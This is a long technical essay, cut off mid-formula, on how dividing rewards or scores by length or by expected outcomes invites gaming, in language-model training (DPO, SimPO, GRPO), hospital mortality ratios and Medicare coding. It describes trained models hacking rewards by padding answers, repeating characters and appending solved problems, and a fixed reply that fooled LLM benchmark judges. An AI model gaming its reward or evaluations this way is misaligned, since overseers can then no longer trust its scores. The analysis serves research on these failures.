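Removing the division made little difference to accuracy, but the model never learned the format. A plausible reason is that the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so without the division, groups that differed only in format gave a weak signal. Dr. GRPO's remedy is therefore less safe when several rewards differ in size.

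An easy reward can still crowd out a hard one under GDPO. In another experiment, models received one reward for solving a mathematics problem and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. With both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly all of the length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. For a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit.

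Paying the length reward only for correct answers worked better. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's results on AIME 2024.

| Method | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With this condition, a wrong answer gets no reward for being short, and groups with no right answers again provide no training signal. The gains were much smaller on other tests. On MATH, an easier test, all four trained versions scored between 93.2% and 94.1%.

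A condition may matter even more when one of the rewards is for safety. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents to act as caregivers, criticizes GDPO for treating safety as one of five rewards to add up. An agent that scores 8 for reaching its goal but commits a safety violation could get a higher advantage than a safe agent that scores 5. Dividing each reward by its own spread puts safety on the same scale as the others, but a large enough gain in the other rewards can still outweigh a safety violation.

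## Preference optimization with likelihood per token

A language model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is tiny for any long text, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. A token's log-probability is zero if the token is certain and negative otherwise, so nearly every extra token lowers the response's total. Dividing the total by the number of tokens removes this penalty on length, but then adding predictable text can raise the score.

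Suppose a response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.9. Its total is −90 and its score per token is −0.90. Now add 50 predictable tokens that average −0.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 90% each:

(−90 − 5) ÷ 150 = −0.63

Padding has lowered the total from −90 to −95 but raised the score per token from −0.90 to −0.63. Adding a token raises an average when the token's value is above that average, so any token with a log-probability above −0.9, or a probability above 41%, would have raised the original score.

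A model can easily produce predictable tokens by repeating itself. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) repeated sentences up to 100 times in the input of a 750-million-parameter model. After one repetition, more than 90% of a sentence's tokens had a higher probability than they had the first time. The probabilities kept rising with further repeats before levelling off. This happened even with strings of random tokens, but the effect was stronger for ordinary sentences, which started with higher probabilities.

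A model can exploit this only if it writes the responses that the formula scores, which it doesn't do in the most common form of preference optimization.

### DPO's summed reward

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. It instead calculates a reward from the model under training:

reward = β × log(probability under the current model ÷ probability under the reference model)

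The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and β is a constant that the developer chooses. The logarithm is a sum over tokens, and each term measures how much more or less probable that token has become. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the loss that training reduces is

−log σ(reward of w − reward of l)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference into a predicted chance that people prefer w.

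The reward is a sum over tokens, so it depends on length. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.1 in two responses, one of 300 tokens and one of 100. Their rewards are 30β and 10β, although the change per token is the same. If the longer response is preferred, as it often is, slightly raising the probability of all its tokens is enough to fit the pair.

Park and Ermon (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO significantly exploits length, and linked this to the model's behaviour on responses unlike its training data. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that DPO lengthened the answers and raised the win rates of TÜLU 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. When the comparison took length into account, the gain shrank from 4.7 points to 3.2 for the smallest model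 and from 8.3 to 7.0 for the largest, so most of the improvement was not due to length.

Park and Ermon's remedy adds α × (length of w − length of l) to the difference in rewards inside σ. When the preferred response is longer, this term already accounts for part of the preference, so the pair has less effect on the model. The term penalizes length at a fixed rate, α, which the developer sets. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), answers from this method were about 38% shorter than those from an iterated form of DPO on one model, but only 6% shorter on another.

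### SimPO's average

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, divided by length instead. They also dropped the reference model, so the reward is the average log-probability per token multiplied by a constant:

reward = (β ÷ length) × log-probability of the response

Their loss is

−log σ(reward of w − reward of l − γ)

The margin γ is the amount by which the preferred response's reward should exceed the rejected one's. If the preferred response has an average log-likelihood of −0.8 per token, the rejected one has −1.0, and β is 2, the rewards differ by 0.4. With a margin of 1.0, training still pushes the two rewards apart strongly.

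Meng and colleagues chose the average log-probability per token because it approximates what a model maximizes when it generates text. DPO's reward often ranks responses differently. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly, the rejected response had the higher average.

Without a reference model, using total log-likelihood would cause a serious problem when the preferred response is longer, because training would have to make long text much more probable. Suppose a preferred response has 200 tokens, a rejected one has 100, and both have an average log-likelihood of −1 per token. Their totals are −200 and −100. To rank the preferred response first, training would have to raise its average above −0.5 if the other stayed the same.

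Meng and colleagues tested this by removing the division. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for answer length, for two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

| Training method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without the division by length | 11.9% | 19.1% |

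Without the division by length, the models wrote long, repetitive text. Removing it also makes the rewards hundreds of times larger for a given β, which could have contributed to the poor results. But CPO, a similar method that uses the total log-likelihood with a much smaller β and an extra training term, also did worse than SimPO, at 9.8% and 23.8%. This suggests that the division helped by more than making the rewards smaller.

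SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's in three of the four main experiments. The largest increase, 26%, was with Mistral-Base. In that experiment, Park and Ermon's fixed penalty on length made answers 10% shorter than DPO's and raised the win rate to 17.4%. SimPO's win rate was higher still, but a developer who mainly wants short answers would do better with the penalty.

Average log-probability also tends to rise with length. On responses kept out of training, Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the two, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that longer responses always score higher. It was 0.82 for SimPO without the division by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. The last figure is close to that of the model before preference training, so the tendency exists even when nobody has trained the model to pad.

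### Comparisons since 2024

Later work has tested both SimPO and *length-normalized DPO*, which keeps the reference model but averages DPO's reward over tokens. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes length-normalized DPO as more concise and more stable in training than the original DPO.

*FuseChat-3.0* (2025) compared DPO with and without dividing by length on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found the largest gains in mathematics and coding. *MDPO* (Lin, 2025) compared DPO with SimPO on mathematics problems. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two methods on three chat models, again using win rates adjusted for length.

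| Source | Model and measure | DPO | Version with division by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FuseChat-3.0* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, overall score | 46.2 | 47.3 |
| Lin | Qwen2-7B-Instruct, GSM8K accuracy | 81.9% | 82.1% |
| Lin | Qwen2-7B-Instruct, MATH accuracy | 54.6% | 54.9% |
| Im and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct, win rate | 23.7% | 26.3% |
| Im and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, win rate | 21.7% | 26.7% |
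| Im and colleagues | OLMo-7B-SFT, win rate | 9.0% | 5.2% |

Only the first row isolates the effect of the division, because SimPO also removes the reference model and adds a margin. Lin's differences amount to only about 15 of the 5,000 problems in MATH. The OLMo result is a real exception, but Im and colleagues suspect that the model is generally hard to train with SimPO, since it did best with the smallest learning rate, margin and β.

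*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), which gives some tokens more weight than others, reports that dividing the reward by length significantly lowered the model's scores on two chat benchmarks. However, dividing by length also reduces the effective β. If a response has 300 tokens and β stays the same, its reward shrinks by a factor of 300, and the constraint that keeps the model near its reference weakens too. The lower scores may therefore have come from this change of scale.

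A fair comparison requires restoring the scale, which *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does by multiplying β by the median response length in the training data. With an original β of 0.05 and a median length of 300 tokens, the new β would be 15. The summed and averaged rewards then give the same difference when both responses in a pair have exactly 300 tokens, and the methods differ only on other pairs.

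Developers still divide the reward by length. *Limite 1B* (November 2026), a technical report, uses length-normalized DPO with a β of 5, on the grounds that a summed reward partly reflects length instead of quality. The argument for doing this with stored data is reasonable, but the cleanest of these comparisons shows a gain of only about one point.

### A weaker push against long bad answers

Dividing by length also changes how strongly each token affects training. In SimPO, the push on each token's log-probability is

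- + βs ÷ length of w, for tokens in the preferred response
- − βs ÷ length of l, for tokens in the rejected response

The weight s lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. For the same s, each token in a long rejected answer therefore gets a weaker downward push than a token in a short one, as under GRPO. In DPO, the push per token does not depend on length.

If a long rejected answer is bad because it rambles, dividing by length has the wrong effect, because it weakens the downward push on each token. A model could see many examples of rambling and learn only weakly from each token. But the division also weakens the upward push on long preferred answers, and Meng and colleagues point out that long responses can dominate training without it. Which effect matters more depends on the lengths and quality of the pairs.

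The weaker push follows from the formula, but its effect on finished models is a prediction. SimPO's longer answers are consistent with that prediction but don't confirm it, because SimPO differs from DPO in other ways. A direct test would still divide the preferred response's log-likelihood by its length, but divide the rejected response's log-likelihood by a constant.

*REFA* (2024) identifies another weakness of per-token scores on stored data: training can lower the score of rejected responses by teaching the model to end similar responses early. This makes sense if shorter text tends to have a lower average score, as the correlations suggest. The model then learns when to stop instead of what was wrong with the answer. *REFA* adds a penalty for ending too soon and predicts that the problem will be worst when response lengths vary widely.

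### Stored pairs and the model's own answers

When a model trains on a fixed dataset, the lengths in the loss are constants. Training can change the probability of every token in a stored response but cannot add tokens to it, so it cannot reduce the loss by adding predictable tokens like the 50 in the opening example. The trained model may still write longer or shorter answers as a side effect of what it learned.

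The model gains control of the denominator when its own answers enter the calculation. This can happen in three ways:

- Developers rank the model's answers by likelihood per token and use the ranking to make new preference pairs.
- Developers choose pairs by another ratio, such as factual precision, which can favour answers with fewer claims.
- Reinforcement learning uses likelihood per token as a reward for each new answer.

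Ranking answers by likelihood per token would favor the padded answer from the opening example over the original. With a β of 2.5, the padded answer's SimPO reward would be 0.67 higher, more than twice the 0.3 margin that Meng and colleagues used for Mistral-Instruct. A model trained on such pairs would learn to pad, and if developers repeated the process, the next round of candidate answers would contain more padding.

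The SimPO experiments do not test this prediction. For the Instruct models, Meng and colleagues generated five answers per prompt with the model itself. But they used a separate reward model, PairRM, to pick the best and the worst, so an answer could not enter the preferred set just by being predictable. They also generated the answers only once, before training began.

Length-normalized DPO would create a different incentive if developers used it to rank new answers. A token adds zero to an answer's total log-ratio when the current model and the reference model assign it the same probability, however high or low. Suppose a 100-token answer has a total of −20, or −0.20 per token. Adding 50 such neutral tokens raises the score to −0.13. If the total were +20, the same padding would lower the score from 0.20 to 0.13. Such padding therefore helps only answers with negative scores. These may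 be common, because DPO and related methods often reduce the probability of preferred as well as rejected responses, a problem that Im and colleagues set out to fix.

### Likelihood per token as an online reward

The most direct evidence of padding comes from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. They trained models on mathematics problems without checking the answers, using measures of the model's own confidence as the reward in GRPO. The model generated each new answer itself, so it could change both the answer's log-probabilities and its length.

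With the total log-probability as the reward, Qwen2.5-3B's answers quickly became very short and its accuracy collapsed. With the average per token, Qwen2.5-1.5B raised its reward by writing longer answers, and training became unstable. Both changes in length are expected from the arithmetic.

The experiment does not measure how much the division contributed, because the two runs used different models. The smaller model already wrote a lot of repetitive text before training. The fall in accuracy is also weak evidence by itself, since random rewards badly damaged Qwen2.5-3B in the same kind of training. The change in length is more informative, although GRPO's own division by length may have added to it.

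Another reward in the study was based on the model's certainty about each next token, whichever token that was, again averaged over the answer. After a few updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B produced the same character over and over, whatever the prompt. This is an extreme form of the loop that Xu and colleagues described, in which each repetition makes the next more predictable.

Zhao and colleagues' main method used *self-certainty*, which measures how far the model's predictions are from giving every possible token an equal chance. Self-certainty is also averaged over tokens, but it worked much better. Qwen2.5-3B solved 61.2% of the problems in MATH-500 after this training, compared with 54.4% before it and 63.6% after GRPO with known correct answers. So averaging over tokens does not always lead to collapse, even when the model controls the length.

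When a frozen copy of the original model calculated the score, around the 100th update the trained model learned to append a problem it had already solved to its answers. This easy text raised the average, but answers grew much longer and accuracy collapsed. In the same comparison, this did not happen when the scoring model changed along with the trained model.

Updating the scorer was not a complete defence. In the first attempt with Qwen2.5-7B, the model solved the given problem and then went on to an unrelated one. It had done this before training, but did it more as training continued. Zhao and colleagues got stable training after simplifying the instructions, lowering the learning rate and sampling more answers per problem. They changed all three together, so it is unclear which one mattered.

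### An online failure with a different cause

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, also used likelihood per token in online training, and many of their runs failed. But their reward has the opposite sign:

reward = reward model's score − (β ÷ length) × log-probability of the response

Since log-probabilities are negative, subtracting them adds a bonus for unlikely text, which was meant to keep the model's answers varied. In the opening example, the bonus is 0.90β for the original answer and 0.63β for the padded one, so predictable padding lowers the reward. Without dividing by the number of tokens, the bonus would rise from 90β to 95β, and almost any extra token would increase it. Çağatan and Akgün added the division to prevent this.

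They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize online posts. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the 1B and 6.9B models soon began to exploit the reward model. Both trained stably at 10⁻⁷, but the 2.8B model failed even at 5 × 10⁻⁸. Ordinary training, which penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, remained stable at 10⁻⁶.

Çağatan and Akgün attribute the failures to the missing reference model. An ordinary penalty grows as the trained model drifts from the reference, which pulls it back. Their bonus grows when the model makes its own answers less probable, so it can encourage further drift. The difference between successive versions of the model kept increasing even when they tightly limited the size of each update.

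This explanation is plausible, although they ran each setting only once. The failures are evidence about training without a reference model. They don't show that dividing by length causes reward hacking, because every run with the bonus also divided by length, so there is no comparison without the division. Answers also could not exceed 53 tokens, which left little room for padding.

In one follow-up experiment, which comes closer to the predicted problem, they reversed the sign so that the reward increased with likelihood per token. The 1B model then trained stably at the higher learning rate with moderate values of β, and the best run did about as well as ordinary training. No setting they tried gave the 2.8B model a stable improvement. Small values of β stalled learning, and larger ones eventually led the model to exploit the reward. The short limit on answers still makes this experiment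 a poor test of whether the model would pad.

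## Expected outcomes as the denominator

Some hospitals treat much sicker patients than others, so their death rates differ even when their care is equally good. *Risk adjustment* accounts for this by replacing the number of patients in the denominator with the number of deaths a statistical model predicts among them. The resulting score, the *observed-to-expected ratio*, is 1 when as many patients die as the model predicted, and lower is better.

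New York State has judged heart-bypass surgery in this way since around 1990. Hospitals record whether each patient has any of roughly 40 conditions, such as diabetes, kidney failure or an earlier heart attack. A logistic regression then turns the record into a predicted chance of dying:

p = σ(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, as it does in preference optimization. Each x is 1 if the hospital has recorded that condition and 0 if it hasn't, and each b measures how strongly the condition is associated with death across the state. The sum of p over a hospital's patients is its expected number of deaths. Multiplying the ratio of observed to expected deaths by the state's average death rate gives the hospital's risk-adjusted mortality (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004, *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*).

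Suppose a hospital has 12 deaths and a model predicts 10, so its ratio of actual to expected deaths is 1.20. Staff then review the notes and record an extra illness for 75 patients, which raises each one's predicted risk from 2% to 6%. That adds 75 × 0.04 = 3 expected deaths, and the ratio falls to 12/13 = 0.92. The hospital goes from 20% worse than expected to 8% better without preventing any deaths. Better care would have had to prevent three of the 12 deaths to get a similar ratio, 9/10 = 0.90.

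*Risk-Adjusted Mortality* describes a way for a hospital to find the recorded conditions that most increase its patients' predicted risk, and recommends teaching doctors to document them for the sake of "revenue and hospital reputation". In tests on two risk models, 18 of the 25 most valuable conditions were the same, so a hospital that learns to code for one model has learned most of what it needs for the other.

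Operators usually refit their models so that expected deaths match actual deaths overall, which means one hospital's recording can make another look worse. Suppose two identical hospitals each have 10 deaths and 10 expected deaths. If the first changes what it records and raises its expected deaths to 13, there are 23 expected deaths for 20 actual ones. Scaling the expected deaths back to 20 leaves 11.3 for the first hospital and 8.7 for the second, so their ratios of actual to expected deaths become 0.88 and 1.15.

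### Recorded illness in New York

New York published its first hospital results in December 1990. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that between 1989 and 1991 the share of bypass patients whom hospitals reported as having kidney failure rose from 0.4% to 2.8%. Reported congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% to 7.6%, and chronic lung disease from 6.9% to 17.4%. Patients' health can't have worsened enough in two years to explain these increases.

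The innocent explanation, that hospitals got better at filling in a new form, is plausible. *Mandatory public reporting of cardiac surgery outcomes* (Shahian, Torchiana and colleagues, 2019), a study of the similar scheme in Massachusetts, left out the scheme's first year because of coding problems and noted that early New York reports had the same trouble. A hospital that had been leaving out real illnesses was being judged unfairly, and the fuller record made its ratio more accurate. But whatever the motive, fuller recording makes comparisons with earlier years unreliable.

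The table below separates the numerator from the denominator. The New York row is calculated from Hannan and colleagues' 1994 study of the programme. The other two rows use figures that Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues collected in *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1* (2017).

| Bypass surgery | Deaths per patient | Expected deaths per patient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1989–1992 | −21% | +34% | −41% |
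| North-west England, 1997–2005 | −25% | +17% | −36% |
| California, 2003–2006 | −23% | 0% | −23% |

Deaths fell by about the same proportion in all three places. In California, that fall accounted for all of the improvement in the ratio. In New York, more than half of the improvement came from the denominator, and in north-west England about a third did.

Expected deaths can also rise because surgeons really are taking sicker patients. The 2017 review interprets the English figures as evidence that surgeons were not avoiding risky cases. It makes the same point about New York, where the number of bypass patients with a predicted risk above 7.5% grew from 804 in 1990 to 1,391 in 1992. But predicted risk depends on the illnesses hospitals record, so recording more illnesses in the same patients would produce the same figures.

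Settling this requires checking the patients' notes, as reviewers did in Massachusetts. Surgeons and data managers from all 14 of the state's heart-surgery programmes met to check each other's coding of the conditions that counted most, such as cardiogenic shock, in which the heart suddenly cannot pump enough blood. In 2004 the hospitals reported a shock rate of 2.2% to the national database, but the review lowered it to 1.1%. The reviewers examined an average of about 446 entries a year and changed about 83, or nearly one in five.

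The check seems to have changed what hospitals submitted. Between 2007 and 2014 the number of cases they submitted as shock fell by 67%, while bypass operations fell by 10%, and reviewers found less to correct. By 2012 the rates before and after review were nearly the same. Surgeons turning away patients in shock could explain some of the fall in shock cases, but Shahian and colleagues call the evidence on this conflicting and inconclusive. They did find that Massachusetts patients had 21% lower odds of dying within 30 days than patients elsewhere with the same predicted risk.

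### Choosing patients the model misjudges

A surgeon who reports risk factors honestly can still improve the ratio by choosing patients. Suppose the model estimates a patient's risk of death at 5%, but the surgeon, who has met the patient, thinks it is nearer 15%. If the surgeon is right, operating adds an average of 0.15 deaths to the numerator and only 0.05 to the denominator, so the patient counts against the surgeon even though the score is adjusted for risk. The surgeon can therefore gain by excluding patients whose risk the model underestimates, whether or not that risk is high.

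Dranove, Kessler and colleagues tested for this in *Is More Information Better?* (2003), using Medicare records from 1987 to 1994. They compared New York and Pennsylvania, which had introduced report cards for bypass surgery, with the other states. To measure illness in a way surgeons couldn't influence, they used how much Medicare had spent on each patient's hospital care in the year before.

By this measure, and by a similar one based on days in hospital, bypass patients in the two states became 3.7% to 5.3% less ill relative to those elsewhere. Heart-attack patients showed no such change, and they are a useful comparison because hospitals have little control over who arrives in an emergency.

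The same records show how a ratio can mislead. Deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point among patients who had bypass surgery, but did not fall among heart-attack patients as a whole, whether or not they had surgery. Among heart-attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Dranove and colleagues conclude that report cards did harm on balance, at least in their first few years.

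Critics of the study have focused on its use of the previous year's hospital bill to measure how ill patients were, which the 2017 review calls idiosyncratic. The measure is crude, because about 70% of the heart-attack patients had not been in hospital the previous year and so all counted as equally healthy. But it is one of the few measures of illness that surgeons cannot alter, and the accuracy of the clinical records that critics prefer is in doubt. The main findings also held when the comparison was limited to three neighbouring states.

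Data on out-of-state surgery, which don't depend on coding, are evidence against the claim that New York surgeons were refusing many patients. If they had been, more patients should have gone to other states for surgery, but the share who did fell from 12.5–14.3% before the report cards to 11.3% in 1992.

Cutler and colleagues compared hospitals within New York from 1991 to 1999. A hospital named as having high mortality lost about five bypass patients a month out of an average of 50, nearly all of them low-risk. Its risk-adjusted mortality then fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 3.8%. This fall is the best argument for publishing the figures, though some of it may reflect earlier bad luck, and risk-adjusted mortality would also fall if the hospital had started recording more illnesses. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues' August 2026 review, *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic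 Surgery*, still finds both modest gains in some outcomes and avoidance of high-risk patients.

### Palliative care codes in England

When a mortality ratio divides actual deaths by expected deaths, a hospital can improve its score by recording more patients as dying. England's *hospital standardised mortality ratio*, developed by Brian Jarman and published by the company Dr Foster, adjusted for whether a patient had a code for palliative care, which aims at comfort instead of cure. Suppose 20 patients with a 10% predicted risk of death receive the code, and their predicted risk rises to 60%. Expected deaths rise by 10, so a hospital with 50 deaths against 50 expected improves from 1.00 to 0.83.

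In the early 2010s, some English hospital trusts used the palliative care code for almost none of the patients who died, while others used it for more than 40% of them. Some of this gap reflected real differences in patients, since a hospital with a specialist palliative team will care for more dying patients, and some arose because trusts interpreted the coding rules differently.

Bottle, Jarman and Aylin (2011), in *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratios*, recalculated the ratio in several ways, including without the palliative adjustment. The versions agreed closely for most hospitals, but differences of up to 10 points were common, on a scale where 100 is average. Dropping the palliative code affected two hospitals in particular. The code could therefore make an individual hospital's poor ratio look acceptable, although it could not have produced the national pattern of good and bad ratios.

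Blaming a high ratio on coding can also be a mistake. In 2007 Dr Foster published a mortality ratio of 127 for Mid Staffordshire, meaning 27% more deaths than expected. The trust's managers attributed the figure largely to poor coding and began improving the coding. Later inquiries found appalling neglect of patients.

The SHMI, the official indicator that NHS England now publishes, leaves the palliative care code out of its model and reports the share of deaths with that code separately. A hospital can no longer lower its ratio by using the code, but a trust that runs a hospice ward looks worse than it should, and readers have to allow for that themselves. The share of deaths with the code has more than doubled since the indicator began in 2011, even though the code doesn't affect the ratio, so not every rise in coding should be treated as gaming.

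### Diagnoses that multiply a payment

The largest sums ride on a predicted outcome that is not a denominator at all. In Medicare Advantage, older Americans get their Medicare benefits through a private insurer, and the government pays the insurer a fixed amount for each person:

payment = base rate × risk score

The risk score predicts how much the person's care will cost, given age, sex and recorded diagnoses. Recording more diagnoses can inflate this prediction, just as it can inflate an expected outcome used as a denominator, but here the prediction multiplies income instead of shrinking a ratio. With a base rate of $12,000, raising a score from 1.0 to 1.1 brings in another $1,200 a year for the same person. Doctors in traditional Medicare are mostly paid for each service, so they have much less reason to record every diagnosis.

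Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, measured inflation by tracking the average score of whole counties as the share of people in private plans changed. Comparing scores in private plans and traditional Medicare directly would not reveal inflation, because different people choose private plans. If people only switch from one to the other, the county's average score should stay the same, however healthy the switchers are. If 20% of the county switches and the new plans record enough to raise each switcher's score by 10%, the county's average rises by 2%. They found that people in private plans generated scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have under traditional Medicare.

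The latest official estimates fall within that range. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, puts the gap at about 14% in 2024 and projects about 10% for 2026. The law requires a deduction of at least 5.9% from every plan's scores, but the scores are still about 4% too high, which costs $22 billion out of $615 billion.

Most of the decline comes from a new risk model, phased in between 2024 and 2026, designed to give less weight to differences in coding. MedPAC estimates that it narrowed the gap by 2.9 percentage points in each of those years. Changing the traits in the model therefore reduced the effect of coding differences, which a flat deduction cannot do because plans vary so much in how far they inflate their scores. In 2024, 16% of enrollees were in plans that inflated their scores by less than the deduction, so those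 plans were underpaid on this count, while eight insurers had scores more than 20% above traditional Medicare.

Insurers reply that they find illnesses that traditional Medicare misses. MedPAC accepts that fuller records are one cause and fraud another, but says that the available data often can't separate them and that the cause doesn't change the size of the payment. The model estimates what a diagnosis costs from traditional Medicare's records, which list an illness for only some of the people who have it. If a plan also records the milder cases, it receives the price of a typical recorded case for each one, so the payment is too high even if every diagnosis is true.

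The size of the gap is in dispute. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by leaders of CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, that puts it at only 1.5% to 2%. *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service*, an article in the trade publication Becker's, also reports that CMS leaders released their own estimates in 2026. Nobody can observe the score that a person in a private plan would have had in traditional Medicare, so every figure depends on the method used to estimate it.

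### Win rates adjusted for length

Language model evaluations have a similar problem. Human voters and automatic judges tend to prefer longer answers, so a model can win comparisons by being wordy. Evaluators could divide the score by length, but most have borrowed the hospitals' approach. They estimate how much of the score to expect from length alone and credit the model with the rest.

This method subtracts the expected result inside a regression instead of dividing by it. The incentive is much the same, except that the goal is to lower the expected figure, not raise it. A hospital benefits when its patients look sicker, because the model then predicts more deaths. For a language model, the benefit comes from answers that look likely to score badly, since any score above the prediction counts as quality.

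In AlpacaEval, a judge model chooses between a model's answer and a baseline model's answer to each of 805 instructions. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices, predicting the chance of a win from which model wrote the answer, how much longer it was than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction was. They then set the length difference to zero and calculated how often the model would have won. Researchers reported these length-adjusted win rates for SimPO and many other training methods.

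When the same baseline model was asked to be brief or detailed, its unadjusted win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. After the adjustment, it ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment also raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's voters like long answers too, so the higher correlation doesn't prove that the adjusted score measures quality. It suggests that the judge had been more biased toward length than people are.

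Dubois and colleagues also found a weakness in their method. The regression estimates the effect of length separately for each model, from that model's own answers, so a model can influence its own adjustment. Suppose a model answers a fifth of the questions properly, at the same length as the baseline, and wins half of those. It answers the rest with a single word and loses them all. Its true win rate is 10%, but the regression attributes the losses to short length and predicts a win rate near 50% at equal length, in effect dropping the one-word answers from the count. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the estimated effect of length small, which reduces the gain from this trick without removing it.

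Later in 2024, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues) described a cruder attack that ignored length. It used one fixed reply, unrelated to any question, that was designed to confuse the judge about what it was comparing. The reply achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5%. No adjustment for length could have helped, because the verdicts fed into the regression were already wrong. The hospital equivalent is falsifying the count of deaths rather than inflating the number expected.

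### Style control on public leaderboards

In August 2024 the team behind Chatbot Arena extended the idea to formatting. Arena ranks models with a regression in which the chance that one answer beats another depends on the difference between the two models' strengths. *Style control* adds four more differences, in length and in the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists:

chance that A wins = σ(strength of A − strength of B + effect of style differences)

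All models share the same style effects, so one model's behaviour cannot change them much, whereas it could on AlpacaEval. Length was by far the largest of the four style effects. The adjustment lowered GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini in the ranking and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

The team chose the four traits, and a model can still gain from any trait they left out. In April 2025, for example, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. The model wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis and ranked second. Style control lowered it only to fifth. The version Meta released to the public was tested soon afterwards and ranked around 32nd.

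The two versions were different models, so charm doesn't explain all of that gap. But the adjustment removed only a small part of it, as one would expect if voters were responding to warmth and enthusiasm while the regression controlled for features such as headings. The Arena team published an experimental control for sentiment and emojis the same month.

In May 2025 Arena made the style-controlled ranking its default, so the choice of traits now affects the order that most visitors see. Im and colleagues still used length adjustment in 2026 to compare DPO with SimPO. Neither method has a settled list of traits to adjust for. A longer list closes more loopholes, but each addition risks discounting something that readers were right to like.

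### Taking length out of the reward

Developers can also take length out of the reward used in training. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, start with an ordinary reward model and estimate, from many scored answers, the average reward at each length. They then subtract it:

adjusted reward = reward − average reward of answers of similar length

Suppose a 400-token answer scores 3.0 where answers of that length average 2.6, and a 100-token answer scores 2.2 where the average is 1.5. Subtracting the averages leaves rewards of 0.4 and 0.7, so the short answer now wins. Across 33 reward models, this correction raised the average score on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, by 3.11 points. Models trained with the corrected rewards also had higher length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, but this is weaker evidence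 because the training and the test both adjusted for length.

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) builds the separation into the reward model. It trains two outputs together, one that correlates with length and one that is as uncorrelated with it as possible, and uses only the second in reinforcement learning. Zero correlation rules out only a straight-line relation, so the reward could still favour medium-length answers over both short and long ones, and training would then push the policy towards medium length.

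Both methods learn the relation between length and reward from answers written before training. If the policy moves to lengths or styles that were rare in that sample, the expected reward will be estimated from very little data, as a risk model's prediction is for an unusual patient. Hospital schemes address this by refitting the model regularly. In training, this means scoring fresh answers from the current policy, but if the policy has begun to pad every answer, refitting treats the padding as normal.

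Adjustment is harder when the trait is itself a result of the work. If a patient's kidneys fail because of a botched operation and the hospital records kidney failure, a naive risk model will raise the patient's expected risk of death, and the death that follows will count less against the hospital. American hospitals must state whether each diagnosis was present on admission so that a model can exclude the ones that came later. Length has no such marker to show whether an answer is long because it rambles or because it includes the working that made it correct. Arena's team acknowledged when they introduced style control that their regression can't separate the two.

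## Testing a normalized reward before and during training

Before training, a researcher can edit a fixed set of responses, for example by adding padding, and record how the reward changes. This isolates the effect of padding, which a regression on finished answers can't separate from the effect of useful length. During training, the researcher can compare the normalized reward with a version whose denominator the model can't change.

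### Four edits to fixed responses

The test starts with a few hundred responses, good and bad, from the model that training will start from. The researcher makes whichever of these edits apply to the reward:

1. Add true claims that do not help to answer the question.
2. Delete the claims least likely to be true, and check whether the answer is still as useful.
3. Split the reasoning into more steps, or merge it into fewer, without changing the content.
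4. Append text that the model finds easy to predict, such as a repeated sentence.

Let R be the reward before the edit, and let ΔN and ΔD be the changes in the numerator N and the denominator D. The reward then changes by

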